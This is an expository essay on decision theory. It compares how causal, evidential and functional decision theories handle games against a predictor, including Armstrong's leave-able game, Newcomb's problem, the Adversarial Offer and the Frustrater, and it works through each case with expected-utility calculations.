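# Leaving a game against a predictor, and whether it requires non-causal dependence

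## A game against a predictor that one may leave

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure of the outcome. In most of the problems it covers, the uncertain part of the world is unrelated to the agent's mind. For example, whether it rains does not depend on who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Since 1969, philosophers have also argued about problems in which the agent faces a Predictor, who forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs according to the forecast. In some of these problems, the Predictor gains whenever the forecast is right, and the agent is free to leave.

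The researcher Stuart Armstrong devised one of the simplest of these games. In each round the player says "zero", says "one", or leaves. If the player names a number and the Predictor's forecast matches it, the player loses 1 unit of utility (a measure of how much the player values an outcome) and the game goes to another round. If the forecast and the number differ, the player gains 3 units and the game ends. Leaving also ends the game, with no gain or loss for that round. The Predictor makes the forecast without using any knowledge of the word the player actually says, so saying the word does not cause the forecast.

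Suppose an onlooker wants to know what a round is worth to someone who plays it. The onlooker needs one figure, the Predictor's accuracy q, which is the probability that the prediction matches the choice the agent makes when it plays. With probability q the player loses 1, and with probability 1 − q the player gains 3, so on average a round brings

q × (−1) + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 4q.

This is negative when q exceeds 3/4, and since leaving pays zero, the onlooker would then advise the player to leave. Repeating the game does not change that threshold. A player who never leaves, and whom the Predictor predicts equally well every time, loses q/(1 − q) rounds on average before the single win of 3, so the whole game has a value of 3 − q/(1 − q).

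| Accuracy q | Value of one round | Value of playing until the first mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | +2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.8 | −16 |

The game is worth playing against a Predictor who only guesses. A player who refuses to leave will lose an average of nineteen games for each win against a Predictor who is right 95% of the time, and will lose every game against a perfect Predictor.

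The onlooker does not have to know why the forecasts match the player's choices. The calculation is the same whether the Predictor has scanned the player's brain or just knows the player's habits. The player's situation is harder, because the player's own choice is one of the two things that match or fail to match. The main theories of rational choice differ on whether the player may use the onlooker's figure. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) goes on playing, because whatever it believes about the forecast, at least one of the two words looks like a good bet to it. Agents that follow the rival theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), leave once they believe the Predictor is accurate enough.

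### Expected utility and three relations

A credence is an agent's degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the credence that it will occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the idea with a student who mistakenly treats his chance of passing an exam as fixed. He decides not to study because he reasons that studying would be wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. Suppose that passing has a utility of 10, that the effort of studying lowers his utility by 1, and that his chance of passing is 0.9 if he studies and 0.5 if he doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5.

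So the weights have to vary with the act. But an act can be correlated with a state of the world for different reasons, and much of the dispute about Predictors is over which of those reasons should affect the weights.

In the student's case, studying helps cause the pass. The same encyclopedia article uses a coin of unknown bias to show how two things can be correlated when neither causes the other. Heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the second, because it suggests that the coin favours heads, but the first toss does not affect the second. Someone who forced the first result by placing the coin heads up on the table would learn nothing about the second toss and would not affect it.

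The third relation, non-causal dependence, is less familiar. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow at that instant, however far away she was, and no signal had to reach her. Had he lived, she would not have been a widow, although it is odd to describe his death as causing something to happen in her. The case comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who wrote about such links in *Noncausal connections* (1974). Theopolis Institute's *Cambridge Non-Events* (2008) summarises a reply by Paul Helm, who held that a change in someone's relations to other people is not an event, and so cannot depend on another event, causally or otherwise.

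Helm's reply does not apply to the Predictor, because making a forecast is an ordinary event, such as writing something down or putting money in a box. Kim's example does not fully apply either. Xanthippe's widowhood follows from the death by the definition of "widow", and it does not come before the death. A forecast comes before the choice, or at least apart from it, and no definition connects the two. The claim that the forecast depends non-causally on the choice is much stronger than the claim about Xanthippe. It means that the forecast would have been different had the choice been different, although the choice does not cause the forecast.

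*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives an example closer to the case. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both work out 6288 + 1048, and both display 7336. Neither affects the other, but their displays match because both compute the same thing. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an agent and a good model of that agent in the Predictor's mind stand in the same relation. They contrast this with causation, as when a scribe copies down what a calculator in Paris displays, and with coincidence, as when a calculator in Tokyo happens to be pink like the one in Paris and would still have been pink if the Paris one had been green.

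The accuracy q measures only how often choice and forecast match. An accuracy of 0.95 is equally compatible with two calculations that run in parallel and with a character trait that shapes the player's choices and that the Predictor has noticed. The rules of Armstrong's game exclude only the possibility that the spoken word causes the forecast.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard problem about Predictors is older than Armstrong's, and in it the agent gains nothing by leaving. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A Predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left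 the box empty if it forecast two-boxing.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick restated the two arguments about what to do for a general readership in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column in *Scientific American*. According to the expected-utility argument, someone who takes only the opaque box will almost certainly find the million there, and someone who takes both boxes will almost certainly find the opaque one empty. If the Predictor is 99% accurate and dollars stand in for utility, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Many readers who wrote to the magazine calculated that one-boxing comes out ahead once the accuracy passes 0.5005, so the Predictor only has to be slightly better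 than chance.

The dominance argument starts from the fact that the money is either already in the box or not. If it is, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both is $1,000 better in every possible state of the world, so it is said to dominate taking one. Many of the letter-writers took this argument for an attempt to outwit the Predictor. Nozick replied that it is not, because people who accept it fully expect to go home with $1,000 and still think taking both boxes is right.

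The student who would not study also used a dominance argument, and it was a bad one, so the principle needs some limit. Nozick at first considered applying dominance only when the probabilities of the states are the same whichever act one performs, which would rule out the argument for taking two boxes. He gave up this rule because of cases like the following. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of a hereditary disease, and the gene for the disease also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The son would enjoy an academic career somewhat more than professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore play baseball, because who his father is was settled long ago and no career will change it. In his view, what matters is whether the act influences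 the state, not just our estimate of it.

The example is a strong argument against the view that correlation alone should guide choice. It is a weaker argument for taking both boxes, and Nozick himself warned against forcing a decision in a hard case by pointing to an easy one that resembles it. Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case for one-boxing on the fact that a Predictor, unlike a gene, models the chooser's reasoning.

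People have never agreed on whether to take one box or both. Of the first 148 letters that *Scientific American* received from readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while most of the others thought the conditions of the problem impossible or inconsistent. But professional philosophers favour two-boxing more often than one-boxing. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from 2020, 39% of the 1,071 respondents who answered the question favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one, and another 31% gave some other answer.

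### What CDT and EDT compute

The two arguments correspond to two ways of weighting outcomes. Write a for an act, s for a state of the world, u(a, s) for the utility of performing a when s obtains, and P for the agent's credences. EDT ranks acts by

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s),

where the sign Σ means that one adds up the products for all the states, and P(s | a) is the credence in s on the supposition that the agent performs a. In words: imagine learning that you had done a, and ask how good that news would be. A follower of EDT chooses the act whose performance would be evidence for the best expected outcome. It makes no difference to the formula whether a causes s, shares a cause with s, or merely tends to accompany it.

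CDT ranks acts by

U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s),

where the states are now complete descriptions of everything that the agent's act cannot cause. The credence P(s) has no a in it, so it stays the same whichever act the agent is considering. In words: keep your opinion of what lies beyond your influence as it is, and ask which act would have the best effects. This is David Lewis's version of the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several others, among them Robert Stalnaker's, which replaces P(s | a) with the credence that s would obtain if the agent were to do a. In Newcomb's problem they all agree.

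A formula with constant credences does not repeat the student's mistake, because Lewis's states include facts about what depends causally on what. One such state is "I shall pass if I study and fail if I do not". The student cannot choose whether that state holds, but if he has enough credence in it, U favours studying.

In Newcomb's problem the formulas rank the choices differently. V is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. To find U, let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the box. U is then p × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for two-boxing, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the value of p, and the Predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison.

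The same thing happens in Armstrong's game. For an agent that follows EDT, saying either "zero" or "one" is evidence of strength q that the predictor forecast that word, so V is 3 − 4q for both words, the same as the onlooker's figure. In orthodox CDT, the formula for U does not include q. It uses the agent's credence about the forecast before the agent takes its own choice into account, though some causal decision theorists think an agent should revise this credence as it deliberates.

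Under both CDT and FDT, an agent considers what would happen if it chose otherwise. Under FDT, the agent does this by supposing that its decision procedure had a different output, so an accurate prediction of that output would also be different.

### Leaving and paying in advance

Newcomb's problem is an awkward test of these theories because no one in it chooses to lose money. Even a two-boxer who is sure that the opaque box is empty collects $1,000. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) pointed out that a low payoff proves little by itself, since for any decision theory one can invent a problem that rewards people for following a different one. They therefore looked for cases in which an agent loses money although it could have declined to play and lost nothing.

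In their main example, Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Her accuracy is 0.75, so a buyer who takes a box finds $3 in it a quarter of the time and loses 25 cents on average. The game has the same structure as Armstrong's, with slightly different stakes. The buyer loses $1 if the prediction matches the choice and gains $2 if it does not. With accuracy q, the average gain from taking a box is 2 − 3q dollars, so leaving is better once q exceeds 2/3.

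Leaving, in this example, means declining both boxes when the seller offers them, which costs nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer then added an earlier stage. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday, she proposes to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. A buyer who accepts is paying in advance to avoid facing the game.

Declining the boxes on Tuesday and paying on Monday to avoid the offer can look like the same precaution, but CDT and EDT treat them differently. A buyer who follows orthodox CDT takes a box on Tuesday, even though declining is free. On Monday the same buyer pays 20 cents to avoid the offer, because Tuesday's choice is then an uncertain event that the buyer assesses as an onlooker would. A sure loss of 20 cents is better than an expected loss of 25. Followers of EDT would decline the boxes on Tuesday, and if they know this about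 themselves, they have no reason to pay anything on Monday. In Armstrong's game, with an accuracy of 0.95, an agent that foresaw that it would not leave would gain by paying any price below 16 to stay out.

An agent that pays in advance uses the correlation between its later choice and the forecast, and CDT permits this. The theories differ on whether the agent may still use the correlation when it has to choose and can leave for free.

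An agent might leave the game because of a coin toss or because it dislikes games. To leave for a good reason, it must reach the decision from its own credences and utilities, by a method of choice that is also defensible in other cases, including that of the scholar's gene. We also can't tell from an agent's leaving what it believes about the link between its choice and the forecast. In *ACDT*, his sequel to the game, Armstrong described an agent that reasons as CDT requires but may add an arrow from its choice to the forecast in its model of the situation, if the arrow makes its expectations more accurate. This agent leaves after a few rounds. Armstrong deliberately took no position on what the arrow represents. It could represent backward causation, the dependence that Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind, or perhaps only a reliable correlation. Which of these relations must an agent take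 into account to leave for a good reason: correlation, causation or non-causal dependence?

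## Causal decision theory and why it keeps playing

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a player should judge acts only by what they cause. Neither choice will change the forecast, so the player should choose the act that would have the best effects, given whatever the Predictor wrote down. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". In Nozick's example, a son might turn down an academic career because choosing it would be a sign that he had the scholar's gene. He would lose the career and keep the same genes. Followers of CDT think that a player who leaves because playing would be a bad sign makes the same mistake.

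Followers of CDT can be sure that the Predictor is right 95% of the time, about them as well as about other people. They deny only that a player's choice can influence the forecast. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, CDT and EDT can use the same formula for expected utility but disagree about which states belong in it. EDT requires states that are probabilistically independent of the act, while CDT requires causal independence. The forecast in Armstrong's game is causally independent of the player's word but not probabilistically independent of it.

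There is also a more intuitive argument for playing. Suppose a friend of the player has read the forecast. If it is "zero", the friend hopes the player will say "one" and win 3, and if it is "one", the friend hopes for "zero". In neither case does the friend hope the player will leave. Since the friend knows everything the player knows and more, it seems odd for the player to leave when the friend is certain to regret it.

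But the same argument would rule out some sensible choices. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe a choice among three closed boxes. The middle box holds $9. One of the outer boxes holds $10 and the other is empty, but the agent does not know which. A friend who could see inside would never recommend the middle box, yet it is the sensible choice. CDT also recommends it, because an outer box has an expected value of only $5 for someone who thinks the $10 is equally likely to be in either. So the case for playing Armstrong's game has to rest on the player's credences and the stakes.

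### What dominance does and does not settle

An option can be better in every possible state and still be the wrong choice, because the act may affect which state comes about, as in the example of the student who would not study. Causal theorists therefore apply the dominance principle only to states that the agent knows it cannot influence. Spencer and Wells call this restricted principle Causal Dominance. It forbids choosing an option if another is better in every such state, and it supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whatever the agent believes about the forecast.

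Causal Dominance does not settle whether to leave Armstrong's game. Saying "one" is better than leaving if the forecast is "zero" and worse if the forecast is "one". The reverse holds for saying "zero", so neither word dominates leaving, and leaving does not dominate either word. A follower of CDT stays in the game because of a more demanding rule, which is to maximise expected utility using credences that do not vary with the act. Someone could consistently accept the dominance argument for two-boxing, reject this further rule, and leave Armstrong's game.

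### Why one word always looks worth saying

Let p be the player's credence that the forecast is "zero", so that 1 − p is its credence that the forecast is "one". A mismatch brings 3 and a match costs 1. CDT then gives the two words these values:

U("one") = 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

U("zero") = 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p

The two values always sum to 2 because p cancels out, so at least one of the words is worth 1 or more, while leaving is worth 0.

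The same result follows from the probabilities. Either p or 1 − p is at least 1/2, so one of the words has at least an even chance of differing from the forecast. An even chance of winning 3 or losing 1 is worth 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The better word is therefore worth at least 1, and exactly 1 when the player thinks the two forecasts equally likely.

The player keeps playing even after a long run of losses. Suppose it has said "one" twenty times and lost every time. It has good evidence that the next forecast will be "one", so p might fall to 0.1. Saying "one" is then worth −0.6, but saying "zero" is worth 2.6. The losses therefore give the player a reason to switch words, and make the next round look more attractive than the first. If the Predictor foresees the switch, the player loses again. After many more losses with both words, the player may stop trying to guess the forecast and return to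 a credence of 1/2, but each word is then still worth 1.

The player does learn from its losses that the forecast will probably match whichever word it says. Its credence that the forecast is "zero", given that it says "zero", may rise to 0.95, and likewise for "one". Both conditional credences are compatible with p = 1/2, and neither appears in the formula for U. The player can therefore expect to lose and still rank one of the words above leaving.

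This calculation treats each round as a separate bet. In the full game, a match also sends the player into another round, so a player that expects to go on until it wins should include its expected losses from later rounds. At an accuracy of 0.95, those rounds are worth −16, because CDT lets an agent assess its own future choices as an onlooker would. With p at 1/2, a word is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−17) = −7, and CDT recommends leaving. If the player instead expects to leave after the next round, it has no later losses to include, and CDT recommends playing that round. The disagreement between CDT and the onlooker is easier to see when there is only one choice.

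### The Adversarial Offer as a single choice

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a buyer has one chance to buy one of two boxes for $1 or refuse both. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are correct with probability 0.75, so a buyer of either box loses $0.25 on average, and the seller gains that amount. The seller can follow CDT herself, because the buyer's choice is, for her, an event to predict.

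A buyer that follows orthodox CDT uses different probabilities. Let p₁ and p₂ be its credences that the seller predicted it would take box 1 or box 2, respectively, and let p₀ be its credence that she predicted a refusal. Box 1 holds money if she predicted box 2 or a refusal, so the buyer's credence that it is full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, because p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1. At least one box therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more of holding $3, and buying it seems worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

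| Credences about the seller's prediction | Value of buying box 1 | Value of buying box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1: 0.5, box 2: 0.5, refusal: 0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Box 1: 0.6, box 2: 0.2, refusal: 0.2 | $0.20 | $1.40 |
| Box 1: 0, box 2: 0, refusal: 1 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

The last row describes a buyer that is certain it will refuse and certain that the seller foresaw this. It therefore thinks both boxes are full and expects to gain $2 after paying for either one. Suppose the buyer is still certain it will refuse, but gives the seller only a 75% chance of having foreseen this and splits the remaining 25% equally between the two boxes the seller might have predicted it would buy. It then gives each box a 0.875 probability of being full and expects to gain a little over $1.60 after paying for either one. The more confident the buyer is that it will refuse, the better buying looks, so refusing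 is not what the theory calls ratifiable.

Once the buyer has paid, it can take its own choice into account, and it now concludes that its box is empty with probability 0.75. It has therefore spent a dollar on something worth 75 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer knew beforehand that it would regret the purchase, whichever box it took.

The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection a causal theorist could make that nobody can predict such a buyer. The buyer will take one of the two boxes, so a seller who guesses at random is right half the time. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, for any positive ε, she can make a profit by replacing the $3 with a sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). For example, a seller with an accuracy of 55% could use $2.10. A follower of CDT would then value the better box at 5 cents or more above its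 price, but would lose 5.5 cents on average. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020, and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. They assume that the buyer has no coin or other random device that the seller can't predict.

Another objection is that CDT was never meant for cases like the Adversarial Offer, so they are not a fair test of it. This objection is awkward for causal theorists, because the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which they use to argue that their theory is better than its rivals.

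### A safe option that pays

Spencer and Wells invented a problem in which the safe option pays more than nothing. The agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable Predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between the boxes. If the Frustrater predicted that the agent would take one of the boxes, it put all the money in the other. If it predicted the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

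| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells think a rational agent takes the envelope. The CDT calculation is similar to the one for Armstrong's game. The amounts in A and B add up to $100 under every forecast, so U(A) + U(B) = 100 whatever the agent's credences are. At least one box therefore has an expected value of $50 or more, while the envelope is worth only $40. So a follower of CDT takes a box, which is almost always empty if the Frustrater is almost never wrong.

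Such cases can arise without an uncanny Predictor. Spencer and Wells describe a commuter who can go home by either of two highways or by ferry. Each day, one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower. She can't tell in advance which is which, but she reasonably believes that commuters think alike. If she chooses a highway, many others have probably chosen it too, so it is probably the slow one. The other drivers' choices don't depend causally on hers, yet taking the ferry seems sensible.

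Spencer and Wells reject CDT's advice in this problem but take both boxes in Newcomb's. They explain the difference by what is available to the agent. One-boxers are richer than two-boxers because they choose in rooms that contain more than $1,000,000, while two-boxers choose in rooms that contain $1,000. The Predictor has given them different opportunities, and two-boxers take all the money available to them. Someone who takes an empty box from the Frustrater can't offer this defense, because the room contained $140, including $40 in an envelope that the agent could have taken with no risk. A player who loses Armstrong's game can't offer it either, since leaving pays the same whatever the Predictor forecast.

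Spencer and Wells even offer a case against Causal Dominance. An agent may press a white or a black button, with either hand, and gets whatever is in the box connected to that button. One box holds $100 and the other nothing. The Predictor scanned only half of the agent's brain and tried to put the money in the box the agent will not choose. The Predictor is right 90% of the time about people who press with the right hand and 50% of the time about people who press with the left. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5. Whichever box holds the money, pressing a given button with the right hand is therefore $5 better than pressing it with the left. But people who use the right hand receive 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15 on average, and people who use the left receive $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that the agent should use the left hand, although the right-handed options causally dominate the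 left-handed ones.

Spencer and Wells therefore replace the dominance argument for two-boxing with an argument about guidance. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can know that taking both boxes is better, and still know this after deciding to take both. In the Frustrater case, deciding on a box gives the agent evidence that the other box is better. Spencer and Wells think an agent must follow CDT's ranking only if that ranking still favours the chosen option after the agent takes its choice into account. So they keep CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem and drop it in the Frustrater case.

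This combination of judgements is hard to turn into a general theory. Borchert and Spencer's *Newcomb, Frustrated* combines the two problems into one with four options. The agent may take box A, box B or an envelope with at least $40 in it, or may pay $20 for the same envelope. One Predictor has divided $200 between the boxes by the Frustrater's method, counting paying for the envelope as taking it. Another Predictor has added $40 to the envelope and to each box if she predicted that the agent would pay. If both Predictors are perfect, EDT values either box at $0, the free envelope at $40, and paying for the envelope at $60. According to CDT, paying is always $20 worse than taking the envelope for free, and at least one of the boxes is always at least $60 better than the free envelope.

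Someone who two-boxes in Newcomb's problem should refuse to pay, since paying puts nothing in the envelope. Someone who takes the envelope in the Frustrater should also avoid the boxes. The remaining option is to take the envelope without paying, but neither CDT nor EDT ranks it first, and no weighted average of their values does either. So an agent that wants to leave games against a Predictor and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem can't get its theory just by mixing CDT with EDT.

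### Spencer's argument from two rooms

Many causal theorists do not share the intuition that one should take the envelope, so Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, argues from a general principle. In his terms, a decision guarantees a sum if the agent knows that some particular option would yield it, and forces a sum if the agent knows that every option would. His Guaranteed Principle states that a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees a sum to one that forces a smaller sum. For example, it would rather choose between $40 and some unknown boxes than be handed $35. This is because a rational agent can ignore options it does not want, so it never prefers to have fewer. The principle does not apply to people who expect to choose badly, since they may have good reason to keep temptations out of reach.

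Spencer then puts the agent in front of two rooms. In Room 1 it gets $35. In Room 2 it faces the Frustrater, who has already predicted what it would take there. His argument has two premises about an agent that follows CDT and knows that it always will:

1. If CDT is true, this agent strictly prefers Room 2.
2. This agent strictly prefers Room 1.

If both premises are true, CDT is false. The first premise follows from the Guaranteed Principle. If CDT is true, an agent that always follows it is rational, and a rational agent prefers Room 2, where the envelope guarantees $40, to Room 1, where the agent can only get $35.

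The second premise depends on what the agent expects to do in Room 2. It knows that it will take one of the boxes, because CDT never recommends the envelope. If it thinks the Frustrater almost perfect, it expects to get about $0. Spencer also works out a case with a less reliable Predictor. The agent has a credence of 0.4 that A holds the whole $100, 0.4 that B does, and 0.2 that each box holds $50. If one box holds all the money, the agent thinks it has a chance of only 0.2 of picking that box. Room 2 is then worth

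0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26,

which is still less than 35. In Spencer's view, the agent is right to choose Room 1, given what it would do in Room 2. Its mistake is to be disposed to take a box there, and a fully rational agent would not need protection from its own later choice.

One way to avoid the conclusion is to let the agent choose a whole plan at the door. By CDT's calculation, the values of "enter Room 2 and take A" and "enter Room 2 and take B" add up to $100, so at least one plan is worth more than $35 and the agent enters Room 2. Spencer answers that the agent has no such option, because at the door it can decide only which room to enter and must choose between the boxes once inside.

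Causal theorists can accept this answer and use it in their own defence. Solomon (2025) explains in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that CDT values an act differently depending on whether the agent is choosing it now or expects to choose it later. The same difference led the buyer in the Adversarial Offer to pay on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale. It is also why a box seems worth $50 or more inside Room 2 but much less at the door. *Frustration and Delay* describes a related choice in which the agent can take one of two boxes now, or accept $1,000 now and pick a box in five minutes. One box holds $1,000,000, and a brain scan has already determined which box the agent will end up taking. An agent who follows CDT declines the free $1,000, despite foreseeing that this will leave them $1,000 poorer with no compensating benefit.

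A causal theorist may say that an agent controls its present act and can only predict its later ones, so the two valuations are answers to different questions. Spencer himself gives this reply some support, since he accepts that a series of rational choices can lead to an avoidable loss. In an example he adapts from Arif Ahmed, an agent first chooses whether to take $10 along with an opaque box, and then bets on whether a Predictor foresaw that choice. The opaque box holds $50 if the Predictor forecast that the agent would leave the $10, and a debt of $50 otherwise. One sequence of choices ensures a gain of $25, but a follower of CDT may incur a sure loss of $15. Spencer does not think this is irrational. The agent's first choice changes its credence about what the opaque box holds, so its earlier and later selves are like two players in a prisoner's dilemma, each doing what is best from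 its own point of view.

He denies that the same defence works for the two rooms. If A and B are equally likely to hold the $100, then the earlier and later selves both value taking A at $50, taking B at $50 and taking the envelope at $40. All three are better than $35, so no conflict of interests explains why the agent prefers Room 1. But a causal theorist can object to the earlier self's figure of $50, because that is the value of a box to someone choosing it now, and at the door the agent is only predicting that it will take one.

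Solomon also questions the intuition in favour of the envelope. People who take a box from the Frustrater do get less than $40 on average. But an agent can use that average as a reason to take the envelope only if it lets its credence about the forecast vary with its choice, which causal theorists already refuse to do in Newcomb's problem. Solomon suggests that the envelope may appeal to people because it is safe, and he shows that a version of CDT that allows for risk aversion can recommend it. An agent that follows this version and expects to take the envelope will enter Room 2, as the Guaranteed Principle requires. Rhys Borchert defends CDT differently, by questioning whether the agent's evidence is specific enough to support the precise credences about the boxes that the calculation against the envelope assumes.

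I think the consistent reply for a causal theorist who rejects both changes is to give up the Guaranteed Principle.

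## Causal decision theory with deliberation, ratifiability and randomising

The calculations so far have used the credences an agent holds before it takes its own choice into account. Many causal theorists think the agent should revise those credences as it deliberates. Since the Predictor is usually right, a player who notices that it is about to say "one" has learned something about the forecast. It can use that information before it speaks, without thinking that its word influences the forecast. If such deliberation led the player to leave, causal theorists could keep their theory and avoid the losses.

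### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the standard example in 1978. A man in Damascus knows he has an appointment with Death at midnight. He can be in Damascus or Aleppo then, and he will survive if Death looks for him in the other city. Death chose the place in advance and is good at predicting where people will be. If the man decides to stay, his decision is evidence that Death will come to Damascus, so he would rather be in Aleppo. Once he decides on Aleppo, he would rather be in Damascus.

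An option is ratifiable if CDT still ranks it first once the agent is sure of taking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea as part of EDT, and Paul Weirich and Harper later combined it with CDT's formula. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, because someone who is sure of doing so expects the opaque box to be empty and still gains $1,000 by taking both. Neither city is ratifiable for the man in Damascus. Suppose survival is worth 10 to him, death is worth 0, and Death is right 95% of the time. If he is sure he will stay, staying is worth 0.5 and going to Aleppo is worth 9.5.

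Armstrong's game adds the safe option of leaving, but leaving is not ratifiable either. If the Predictor is 95% accurate, a player who is sure of saying "zero" values "zero" at −0.8 and "one" at 2.8, and these values are swapped for a player who is sure of saying "one". A player who is sure of leaving expects 0 from leaving but at least 1 from one of the words, whatever the player believes about the prediction.

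Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the Adversarial Offer has no ratifiable option. A buyer who is sure of taking box 1 thinks there is a 0.75 probability that the seller foresaw this and filled box 2. Box 2 then seems worth at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25, while box 1 loses 25 cents on average. The same argument applies to box 2. A buyer who is sure of refusing thinks that both boxes are probably full, so buying seems better. A rule that permits only ratifiable options would therefore forbid every option, including refusing.

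### Deliberation in small steps

Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce treat deliberation as a gradual process. Lu describes the procedure in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics. The agent starts with a credence strictly between 0 and 1 that it will take each option. It uses these credences to work out what the Predictor has probably forecast, then calculates each option's expected utility with CDT's formula. It becomes somewhat more confident that it will take the best option, rather than taking it immediately. This changes its estimate of the forecast, so it recalculates, continuing until it reaches an equilibrium, where it has no reason to adjust its credences further.

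Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that CDT already requires something like this. He was answering Andy Egan, who had described cases such as an assassin deciding whether to pull a trigger when pulling it would be evidence that he has a brain lesion that ruins his aim. Joyce thinks Egan misapplied CDT by making agents commit before they had processed all their information about what their acts would cause.

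In Armstrong's game, let r be the player's credence that it will say "zero", and suppose for now that it is certain to play. If the Predictor is perfect, r is also the player's credence that the forecast is "zero". The usual CDT calculation then gives "zero" a value of 3 − 4r and "one" a value of 4r − 1.

| Credence r in saying "zero" | Value of "zero" | Value of "one" | Next adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
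| 0.8 | −0.2 | 2.2 | towards "one" |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | towards "one" |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.2 | towards "zero" |

Both words are worth 1 at r = 1/2. This also holds for an imperfect Predictor with accuracy q, because the player's credence that the forecast is "zero" is then qr + (1 − q)(1 − r), which equals 1/2 when r does. As long as q is above 1/2, the player still prefers the word it thinks it is less likely to say.

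The player might begin with some credence that it will leave. At an equilibrium, an option can keep a positive credence only if no other option is better. Leaving is always worth 0 and one of the words is always worth at least 1, so the credence in leaving falls to 0. After deliberating, the player no longer prefers either word and is undecided between "zero" and "one", but it still believes that playing is worth 1.

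Deliberation does protect followers of CDT in some other games. Wolfgang Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* discusses one of these, Arif Ahmed's Psycho Insurance. An agent may press a button or not. Pressing costs $1 if a Predictor forecast that the agent would press, and pays $1 otherwise. The agent may then bet that the forecast was right, which gains 50 cents if it was and loses $1.50 if it wasn't. An agent who trusts the Predictor will take the bet. Pressing therefore loses 50 cents under either forecast (−1 + 0.5 or 1 − 1.5). Not pressing gains 50 cents if the forecast was right and loses $1.50 if it was wrong.

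Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.7 that the Predictor forecast a press. Not pressing then has an expected value of 0.7 × (−$1.50) + 0.3 × $0.50 = −$0.90, so orthodox CDT recommends pressing, which guarantees a loss. Schwarz replies that 0.7 is only the agent's initial credence. As the agent becomes convinced that it should not press, it also becomes convinced that the Predictor foresaw this, and it can settle on not pressing with an expected gain of nearly 50 cents.

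Psycho Insurance may have other equilibria. An agent who is sure of pressing expects to lose 50 cents, but apparently expects to lose more by not pressing. There is also a stable state of indecision, with an expected payoff of zero. Permissive CDT accepts any equilibrium, while best-equilibrium CDT, which Schwarz prefers, requires the one with the highest expected utility. This version would not support leaving in Armstrong's game, because leaving isn't an equilibrium there.

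### What indecision is worth

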